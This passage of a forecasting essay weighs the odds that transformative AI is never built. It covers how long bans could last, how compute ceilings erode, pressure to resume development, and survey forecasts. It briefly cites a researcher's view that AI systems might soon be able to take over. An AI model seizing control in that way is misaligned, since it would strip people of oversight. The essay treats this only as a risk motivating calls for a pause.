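The nuclear-powered aircraft is the best remaining precedent for a technology that people never build. It failed partly because missiles and refuelling planes did the same job. Rao describes how aeroplanes replaced airships in a similar way. A replacement for transformative AI would have to do the work of scientists, or of most other workers, more cheaply than people can. Genetically enhanced scientists might do some of this work in a century or so, but they would also be very good at building AI.

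### Would AI stall in the same way?

The best reason to think AI could stall is its cost. By Dreier's figures, Apollo's budget peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money, and the 2023 projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment is nearly five times that. Investors could decide, as Nixon did with Apollo, that they had spent enough. But AI of a given ability gets cheaper every year as algorithms improve, so a project that is unaffordable today may be affordable after a few years of stagnation. By contrast, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later American nuclear reactors cost more than the first of the same design.

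Demand for AI is also stronger and more varied. Apollo and the nuclear bomber each had one customer, the US government, and a change of president was enough to end them. AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses, as well as to governments. Data-centre owners are also helping to restart two of the stalled technologies, supersonic flight and nuclear power, by buying Boom's turbines and looking for nuclear electricity.

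A technology also stalls more easily when it has few developers. Only two countries seriously tried to land people on the Moon in the 1960s, and the race ended once the United States had succeeded and the Soviet Union had failed. Advanced AI has several developers, and if most of them gave up, the others could hire their researchers.

AI that can do only part of a job is still useful, unlike half a reactor or a rocket that gets halfway to the Moon. A model that can do a tenth of an accountant's work already saves the accountant time, and the income from it can fund the next model. Engineers working on the nuclear-powered bomber needed funding for the whole aircraft before it could do anything.

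AI therefore seems more likely to stall through a slow rise in costs, like the one that stopped American reactors, than through a sudden loss of interest. Governments could require licences, long safety tests and expensive insurance, and towns could refuse permission for data centres, without any politician having to defend a ban. Each year of delay would cost a developer a lot, because the chips it had already bought would be ageing.

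But the stall in American reactor construction didn't spread to other countries. American electricity companies could burn coal and gas instead, and they didn't lose customers to cheap reactors in France. An American AI company has to compete with any foreign model that people can download, so for AI to stall the same way, costs would have to rise in every country that could build such a model.

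## Could a halt last for centuries?

A permanent ban on transformative AI might have to last for thousands of years. Whether it could last that long depends on how likely it is to end in any given year, and on whether that risk rises or falls over time.

### The yearly risk of ending

The table shows how quickly a halt's chance of surviving falls as its yearly risk of ending rises.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
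|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

For a halt to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, the risk of it ending in any given year can be no more than about 0.01 per cent. That risk includes everything that could end it, such as a government withdrawing, a secret project succeeding or a war between the members. If there were ten equally likely ways for the halt to end, each could happen only once in 100,000 years on average.

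Nobody knows what the yearly risk would be, which makes a very long halt more likely than the table suggests. Suppose a new ban is equally likely to be fragile, with a yearly risk of 2 per cent, or solid, with a risk of 0.02 per cent. The average risk is about 1 per cent, but the chance of lasting five centuries is 45 per cent, because a solid ban usually survives that long. If only one ban in a hundred is solid, the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent. The chance of a very long halt therefore depends mainly on whether a solid ban is possible.

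A ban could also last just long enough for a catastrophe to make the halt permanent. Ord's estimates of the risk of such a catastrophe from nuclear war and pandemics add up to about 3.4 per cent a century. If he is right, a ban with a 1 per cent yearly risk of ending has about a 3 per cent chance of still being in force when one happens. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 26 per cent.

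### Better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Better algorithms would weaken MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP every year, even if everybody obeyed it. The table assumes that the ceiling stays fixed and algorithms keep improving at a steady rate. Its last column also assumes, for illustration, that a dangerous system would need 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms.

| Yearly improvement | Value of the same 10²⁴ FLOP after ten years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP are enough for the dangerous system |
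|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 2.6 times as much | 72 years |
| 1.6-fold | 110 times | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 59,000 times | 6 years |
| 10-fold | 10 billion times | 3 years |

Several estimates put the current fall in the compute needed for a given level of AI performance at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's finding that this requirement halves every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' threefold estimate based on open models. More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concluded that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly ten or more. According to the same article, different statistical assumptions could change some of the estimates almost tenfold.

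The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which combines estimates of training compute with scores on an index of AI capabilities. For each level of capability, it tracks which model so far has reached that level with the least training compute. One commenter thought 60 was too high but three was too low.

The 60-fold estimate measures how fast developers catch up with abilities that somebody else's model already has. They can do this partly by training on stronger models' answers. Under a ban, they could still copy today's best models this way, but there would be no stronger ones to copy.

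Progress beyond today's models would probably be slower. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same. Earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms help large models more than small ones. A ceiling on compute would keep models small, so it might slow the algorithmic progress that would undermine it.

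Even an improvement of only 10% a year would make the same compute about 14,000 times as effective after a century. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A ban lasting centuries would have to stop that research almost completely or keep lowering its limits on compute.

The limits can't keep falling forever without affecting ordinary computers. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second can match the human brain, a person's brain does the equivalent of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 20 years, which is already below MIRI's ceiling. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unregistered, could do that much in two and a half years. This comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and nobody knows how to write a program that learns as efficiently as a child,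 though researchers would have centuries to find out.

Some of this damage would be permanent. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how reversible each one is. It rates company lobbying, refusal to accept inspections and weak enforcement as reversible, so a ban could recover from ten years of bad politics. Governments couldn't make people forget a published algorithm, however, and the paper rates both better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

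### The pressure to resume

People would also have a personal reason to want the ban lifted, because superintelligence might save their lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his 2026 paper, he calculates how much risk a person alive today should accept for that chance.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it now increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true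 for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also counts every year of life equally, leaves out people not yet born, and compares only building superintelligence now with never building it.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it starts at 95 per cent, the best delay is at most about 32 years, whatever the pace of research. A delay of centuries makes sense in this model only if disaster is almost certain and research hardly reduces the risk. The best delay is usually somewhat longer for people who care less about the distant future or who dislike gambling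 with their lives.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people care about, including many people's wish for humanity to continue after they die. Haggstrom expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

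Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only one moral perspective, and says his results don't by themselves support any policy. In 2003, when he also counted future generations, he found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser civilisation would probably hold back despite what people alive today would lose, and that the harder question is whether restraint would work in practice.

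Haggstrom's objections are good reasons not to base policy on the 97 per cent figure. But a ban can fail because the leaders enforcing it want to live longer, even if their reasoning is selfish. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. In September 2025, a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150.

This pressure might fade if medicine improved without superintelligence. If people could already expect another 200 years of life, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's first calculation would fall from 97 to 86 per cent. If they could expect 1,400 years, it would fall to zero. He agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait, although people might still want superintelligence because it could improve their lives.

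### How a ban could become permanent

Bostrom thinks the risk of a permanent halt depends partly on who imposes it. A company with a lead over its competitors could use that lead to do extra safety work, but its pause would end when one of them caught up. A government moratorium could last longer. He thinks officials who introduce one for technical reasons are less likely to make it permanent than a mass movement that turns the public against the idea of superintelligence. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because if it were tightly enforced, nobody could continue the work anywhere.

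A halt could last for centuries without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares a government that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who plans to go into cold water but hesitates at the edge. A swimmer who discounted the future at a constant rate would have to discount it by about 50 per cent a minute to hesitate like this. People hesitate because they give much more weight to immediate drawbacks than to distant ones.

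The same thing could happen even if everyone was consistent. Suppose the officials in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and want superintelligence to arrive in 30 years, when they expect to need its medicine. Thirty years later, their successors will want to wait another 30 years for the same reason.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides earlier moratoria on other technologies into those that soon ended and those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. Biologists largely ended their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms within about a year. The American government stopped funding some risky virus experiments in 2014 and lifted that pause in 2017. According to the essay, there is a considerable chance that society will impose an indefinite ban on AI, though a later government could repeal it.

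Ord thinks a moratorium would probably grow stronger over time, as people got used to it and investors lost interest. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he describes how the taboo on using nuclear weapons strengthened in a similar way. Just after the Second World War, people could have thought nobody was using them only because there was no major war. When the Korean War ended without a nuclear attack, the restraint began to look like a rule.

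If Ord is right, a ban could last far longer than its early years would suggest. Suppose the yearly risk of its ending starts at 5 per cent and halves every 20 years. The ban then has roughly a 23 per cent chance of never ending, and almost all of the risk comes in the first century. If the yearly risk stayed at 5 per cent, the ban would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century.

But the yearly risk of a ban ending may never fall close to zero. If it stops falling at 0.1 per cent, even a ban that everyone considers normal has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving each further thousand years.

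Cheaper technology could also cancel out the effect of habit. If each group able to build transformative AI becomes half as likely to break the ban every 20 years, but the number of such groups doubles over the same period, the total risk stays about the same. Even if algorithms improved by only 1.1-fold a year, the compute needed for a given system would halve about every seven years. Ord suggests restricting the supply of chips at its source, for instance by having ASML stop making its most advanced machines. That would slow growth in chip production, but wouldn't stop people from improving algorithms on the chips they already had.

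### Can any institution last that long?

Political institutions rarely last for centuries. According to the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, national constitutions since 1789 have lasted an average of about 17 years, which corresponds to about a 6 per cent chance of ending each year. A ban that faced the same risk would have less than a 1 in 300 chance of lasting a century.

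The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last when we know only its age. Something that has lasted *t* years has a *t* ÷ (*t* + *T*) chance of lasting at least another *T* years. This gives the 56-year-old Non-Proliferation Treaty a 36 per cent chance of lasting another century and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another five centuries. These are only rough guides, because we know much more about the treaty than its age, and a new AI ban would have no history on which to base an estimate.

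Some institutions have lasted much longer than any constitution. The Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old, and England and Portugal have been allies since the 14th century, with interruptions. But these are exceptions, and an institution can last while its rules change. The medieval Church forbade Christians to charge interest on loans. Merchants disguised interest as fees or currency-exchange profits, and theologians accepted more and more exceptions. By the 19th century, the Church was letting Catholics charge moderate interest. A ban on transformative AI could weaken in the same way, through exemptions for medicine and defence, without anyone repealing it.

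A stricter enforcer could refuse these exemptions, but it would need a lot of power. One commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses* argues that AGI would keep getting easier to build as other technologies improved, so an indefinite moratorium would require either an end to all scientific and technological progress or constant surveillance of every person and computer. The commenter thinks either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

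That seems too pessimistic for the first few decades, when inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and chip factories. It is more convincing over several centuries, because a dangerous project might eventually need only a few ordinary computers. The main alternative to surveillance would be for almost everyone able to build transformative AI to decide not to, as Ord hopes, though somebody would still have to watch the few who disagreed.

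### A permanent police state

Bostrom warns that enforcing an international ban could eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than earlier dictatorships because, unlike them, it would not have to compete with freer and richer countries. East Germans, for example, could see on West German television how much better their neighbours lived.

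Without AI, a world government enforcing a halt would need an enormous number of people to watch everyone else. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. At the same ratio, a world government would need about 140 million employees and informers. Even with this surveillance, East Germany lasted only 41 years.

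Narrow AI could do much of this work by reading messages and recognising faces, but it wouldn't solve the problem of succession. Every dictator eventually dies, and a successor may want something else. The officials who enforce the rules can also change their minds or start a coup.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could solve these problems. An AI doesn't age, and a regime could store exact copies of its original goals, check later versions against them and correct any changes. It could keep the copies in many places to protect them from local disasters. They concluded that institutions run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

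Their argument makes a permanent police state more plausible in a world with AGI, but less plausible in one that has successfully banned it. A regime of human officials would lack most of the advantages they describe. If it built AGI to keep itself in power, it would probably have built transformative AI too, ending the halt.

A ruler who lived for centuries might avoid part of this problem, because there would be fewer successions. Caplan also thought that longer lives could make dictatorships more stable. But the ruler could still lose a civil war, or stay in power and end the ban after deciding that AI guards would be more loyal than human ones.

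A world government without AGI could plausibly enforce a ban for several generations. Enforcing one for a thousand years would require it to be far more stable than any government in history.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could start now to measure how quickly a compute limit weakens. They could train models with no more than 10²⁴ FLOP, without using answers from larger models, and record how much the best result improves each year. Governments would have years to adjust their limits if the improvement was close to Gundlach's 1.6-fold, but a fixed limit would be almost useless within a few years if it was closer to tenfold. The test would be more informative if some teams also had to work without new published research, as they might under a ban.

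Only a real ban could show whether Ord is right that restraint gets easier with time. MIRI's draft calls for a review conference every three years, where observers could count how many governments asked for exemptions or threatened to leave. If fewer governments did either over the first ten reviews, even though AI had become cheaper to build, that would be good evidence that the ban was getting stronger. A ban lasting 500 years would face about 166 reviews, and it would need a 99.6 per cent chance of surviving each one to have even a 50 per cent chance of surviving them all.

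Evidence about police states would take longer to collect. Several authoritarian governments already use AI for surveillance, and some will have to replace an ageing leader in the next few decades. If they handle these successions much better than earlier dictatorships did, and keep the same policies afterwards, that would suggest a regime can become very stable without AGI.

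## How much probability each route deserves

Forecasters usually predict when advanced AI will arrive, and few publish a probability that it never will. The closest substitute is a forecast for 2100, the latest year that most surveys cover. Someone who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 must put the chance that it never arrives at 20 per cent or less. Their real figure may be much lower, because the 20 per cent also covers arrival after 2100.

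### Forecasts made before 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 75 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 85 per cent, as Hadshar reports. About 30 superforecasters and no more than 15 experts answered the question.

Their forecasts for 2050 suggest that most of the remainder could be AGI arriving after 2100. The superforecasters gave a 79.5 per cent chance of no AGI by 2050 and a 25 per cent chance of none by 2100, a fall of about two-thirds in 50 years. If the chance kept falling at that pace, it would be 8 per cent in 2150 and 2.5 per cent in 2200. The same calculation brings the experts' 15 per cent down to about 1 per cent by 2200. But if some forecasters thought AGI was impossible, their share of the remainder would not shrink over time. The 25 per cent is therefore only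 an upper limit on the chance that AGI is never built.

The ceiling also depends on how transformative AI is defined. Tournament participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any single year before 2100. A follow-up survey used that threshold as its definition of transformative AI. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.75 per cent and experts at 19 per cent. By that definition, the superforecasters' estimate implies a 97 per cent chance of no transformative AI this century. The test is stricter than Karnofsky's, since world growth never came close to 15 per cent a year during the industrial revolution. Still, many superforecasters evidently expected machines that could do people's work but doubted that the economy would change very fast because of them.

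The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of a question matters. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart.

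The combined forecast in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* can't be used to count the researchers who would have answered "never". Half the participants named the years in which the chance of advanced AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100 per cent, so someone who answered 10, 20 and 30 per cent, but thought the chance would never pass 40, would be counted as certain that advanced AI would eventually be built.

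Survey participants also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and to consider only what was feasible. These instructions exclude wars, economic collapse and bans, so the results provide evidence about technical limits but almost none about the other four routes. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls.

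Two models that Open Philanthropy published in 2020 and 2021 leave substantial probabilities, about 22 and 80 per cent, that the technology they forecast will not exist by 2100. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Her model gave about a 78 per cent chance by 2100. Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in, and got 20 per cent by the same date.

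Neither remainder is an estimate of the probability that transformative AI will never be built. Hadshar quotes Cotra's warning that her model probably gives too low a probability for dates as late as 2075, because by then people may well have found "an entirely different path". Davidson deliberately ignored most of the evidence about AI's progress. His 80 per cent was a sensible starting point for someone with no other information, but the results of the past two years have provided a great deal.

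### Forecasts from 2026

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring it asked them for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80 per cent, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and three in four by 2065.

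A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 doesn't imply any chance of a permanent halt. If AGI had a constant 2.2 per cent chance of arriving each year from now on, it would have an 81 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, close to the panel's figure, and would be certain to arrive eventually. The panellists may not believe the yearly chance is constant, but their answers don't rule it out.

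Another question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it. It uses the writer Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Superforecasters gave about 32 per cent.

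In an earlier round, panel members predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the shares as if they were probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticised this, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. The question about AGI before 2100 doesn't have this flaw because it asks for a probability directly.

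The same critic raises a problem that matters more for estimates of "never", which is that people are very bad at putting numbers on unlikely events. Most of the routes to a permanent halt are unlikely. In a 2023 survey by the institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 per cent. When the form asked for odds of 1 in some number, and offered examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second.

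Other forecasters expect AI sooner than the panel does. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put even odds on AGI by 2033. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, though his 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than a century away.

The most dramatic forecast came in November from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

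The speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues too. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given it less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November, and they haven't settled on an explanation. A model that was so wrong over three months could easily be wrong again over the next twelve. Their forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it isn't evidence against a ban. They are urging the whole industry to pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause, after concluding that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, though many others remain sceptical.

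### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Over the past 18 months, AI has mostly progressed faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported followed in November.

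This is a good reason to expect transformative AI sooner than the LEAP panel's median, especially as the panel answered in the spring. But Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but were right about the economy have a better record on it than their test-score forecasts suggest.

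Eighteen months of scores should lower the probability we give to technical limits. They affect the other routes only by shortening the time in which something could stop AI, and they can't show whether a treaty would last for 300 years.

### A simple model

We can express the importance of time with two numbers, which we assume stay the same every year. Let *a* be the annual chance that someone builds transformative AI, if nobody has built it and nothing has blocked it. Let *q* be the annual chance of an event that blocks it forever, such as extinction or a permanent ban.

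1. The chance that a permanent block happens in the first year is *q*.
2. The chance that neither thing happens in the first year is 1 − *a* − *q*, so the chance that the block comes in the second year is (1 − *a* − *q*) × *q*.
3. Each later year multiplies the chance by another 1 − *a* − *q*. Adding up all the years gives *q* ÷ (*a* + *q*).

The formula compares how likely transformative AI and a permanent block each are in any given year. If transformative AI is 99 times as likely, it has a 99 per cent chance of coming first.

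To use the formula, we need values for *a* and *q*. As an illustration, we set *q* to 0.13 per cent a year. Of that, 0.03 percentage points are for catastrophes, close to Ord's estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which total about 3.4 per cent a century. The other 0.1 points, a number we invented, cover permanent bans, permanent refusals and a permanent end to research. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher *q*. Its second column gives the time by which transformative AI would have an even chance of existing if nothing could block it.

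| Yearly chance of arrival (*a*) | Median wait | Permanent halt if *q* = 0.03% | If *q* = 0.13% | If *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 3% | 23 years | 1% | 4.2% | 14% |
| 1% | 69 years | 2.9% | 11.5% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 23% | 57% | 83% |

The first row roughly matches the AI Futures Project's forecast. A rate of 2.2 per cent a year, which fits the LEAP panel's answer, would give 5.6 per cent with the middle value of *q*. People who agree about bans and catastrophes may therefore still disagree about whether AI will ever be built, because they disagree about how long the engineering will take.

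The formula assumes that transformative AI is possible. If it isn't, the halt is permanent whatever *a* and *q* are, so we need to add a chance of impossibility, *u*. The total is then *u* + (1 − *u*) × *q* ÷ (*a* + *q*). If *u* is 2 per cent, again only an illustration, the total is 3.3 per cent when *a* is 10 per cent and 13.3 per cent when *a* is 1 per cent.

More years without transformative AI would raise *u*, but slowly. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that transformative AI is impossible, and that it otherwise has a 2.2 per cent chance of being built each year. If developers worked freely until 2100 and still hadn't built it, Bayes' theorem would raise the chance of impossibility to only about 10 per cent, and slow progress would remain the much likelier explanation.

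### Where the model fails

Nobody knows *a*, and putting a single best guess into the formula gives too low an answer. A constant 5.6 per cent a year matches Ord's median of 2038 but leaves only a 0.3 per cent chance that the wait exceeds a century, whereas he thinks that chance is about one in ten. We get much closer to his view if *a* has a nine in ten chance of being 6 per cent and a one in ten chance of being 0.1 per cent. With *q* at 0.13 per cent, the chance of a permanent halt is then about 7.6 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent under the constant rate. Three-quarters of the higher figure comes from the one case in ten where progress is very slow.

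The rates will also change over time. If AI speeds up AI research, *a* could rise steeply within a year or two. It could also decline for centuries. Suppose *a* starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 0.5 per cent of its value each year as the number of researchers falls. The annual chances then sum to 2 over all future years, and the probability that transformative AI never arrives is *e*⁻², or about 14 per cent. The formula would wrongly give 0 per cent, because no single event blocks transformative AI in this example and *q* is therefore zero.

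Temporary delays don't fit the formula either. A ban that lapses after 50 years isn't a permanent block, so it adds nothing to *q*. But it keeps *a* close to zero while it lasts, and if the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is 0.03 per cent a year, the chance of one during the ban is about 1.5 per cent.

Finally, *a* and *q* probably rise together, because governments are more likely to ban a technology that looks close and frightening than one that looks centuries away. If AI progress doubled *a* and the resulting alarm doubled *q*, the chance of a permanent halt would stay the same, but we would learn the outcome much sooner.

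### Why the routes are not independent

A single disaster could start several of the halts. In the June survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Such an event might persuade the United States and China to pass national bans and negotiate a treaty at the same time.

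A single disaster could make several countries more likely to stop, so a halt built from separate national laws is more likely than multiplying their individual chances would suggest. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would give each of two countries a 50 per cent chance of stopping, and that each has only a 2 per cent chance without it. Each country then has a 6.8 per cent chance of stopping overall. If their decisions were independent, the chance that both stopped would be about 0.5 per cent. Because the same disaster would affect both, the chance is about 2.5 per cent.

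Some events make one route more likely and another less likely. A war over Taiwan would destroy chip factories and might slow AI for years, but it would also end any chance of inspections in China and could start a military race. A long technical stall could reduce the profit companies would lose under a ban, but also make voters less interested in passing one. A ban could lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, but also leave more time for a nuclear war to happen before transformative AI is built.

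The routes can also overlap. If a ban lasts for 200 years and then a plague kills everyone, the plague makes the halt permanent, but without the ban transformative AI might have been built before the plague. Counting this case under both routes would overstate the total. If each of the five routes had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the total chance of a permanent halt would be 10 per cent if no two could happen together and 2 per cent if they always happened together.

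The strongest connection between the routes is the date when AI would otherwise arrive. If developers build transformative AI in 2028, there is no time for a treaty or a population decline, and a nuclear war probably won't happen first. If they need until 2200, all three are much more likely to come first.

### Credences for the five routes

The table below gives the chance that each route begins before anyone builds transformative AI and, separately, the chance that it then lasts forever. The fourth column gives their product, first for the two low figures and then for the two high ones. Only the range for another catastrophe comes from published estimates. It runs from the tournament superforecasters' figure for a 12-year wait to Ord's figure for a 50-year wait. The other ranges are judgements, and so is the way the catastrophe range is divided between the second and third columns.

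| Route | Begins in time | Permanent if it begins | Permanent halt | Main evidence | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ban | 3–15% | 1–10% | 0.03–1.5% (judgement) | The United States rejects global rules, and MIRI's draft is meant to end | A deal between the United States and China that also limits narrow AI |
| National moratoria and moral refusal | 1–5% | 1–10% | 0.01–0.5% (judgement) | Refusal has lasted best where people gave up little | A leading country giving up profits that its rivals keep earning |
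| Technical limits | 20–50% | 1–5% | 0.2–2.5% (judgement) | AI is still improving, and the impossibility proofs have gaps | Decades of well-funded failure, or a sound proof |
| End of economic growth | 3–50% | 0.3–2% | 0.01–1% (judgement) | Birth rates are falling, but some groups are still growing | Low birth rates spreading to every large religious group |
| Another catastrophe | 1–5% | 1–34% | 0.01–1.7% (published) | Forecasters disagree widely about engineered plagues | Better evidence on whether survivors could rebuild |

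The table puts the chance of an international ban no higher than 15 per cent because governments may restrict individual AI products without taking the much larger step of stopping every project in the world. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in June, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The chance that a ban then lasts forever is low because even a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of ending would probably end it within a thousand years.

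National bans score lower because several governments would have to make the same decision without a treaty. Researchers do seem to be moving towards restraint. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 per cent of respondents preferred slower progress over the following five years and 38 per cent preferred faster. Three years later, more than half the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. A majority for slowing down is also far from near-unanimous refusal in every generation.

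For technical limits, the "begins in time" figure is instead the chance that today's methods stall before they produce transformative AI. That chance is quite high if Ord is right that researchers may need new ideas. The second figure is the chance that no other method ever works, which is low because human brains already do what such a method would have to do and people would have centuries to try.

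The end of economic growth has the widest range in the second column because its probability depends almost entirely on the date. If transformative AI has a 2.2 per cent chance of being built each year, which fits the LEAP panel's answer, there is a 51 per cent chance that nobody will have built it by 2056, the earlier of the two forecasts for the world's peak population. People who share the AI Futures Project's expectations would put that chance at a few per cent. Either way, population decline would have to continue in every culture for a very long time to stop research completely.

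Another catastrophe has the widest range in the third column because so much depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

The fourth column adds up to between about 0.3 and 7 per cent. A long wait for AI would raise almost all five estimates, so they are more likely than independent estimates to be at the top of their ranges together. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years should put the total below 1 per cent, while someone who accepts the LEAP panel's dates could reasonably put it at 5 per cent.

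Someone who keeps *q* at 0.13 per cent and thinks transformative AI is possible would have to put *a* at about 0.5 per cent a year to reach 20 per cent. That rate implies a median wait of more than 130 years, whereas the median expert on the panel expects AGI by 2050 if it comes this century.
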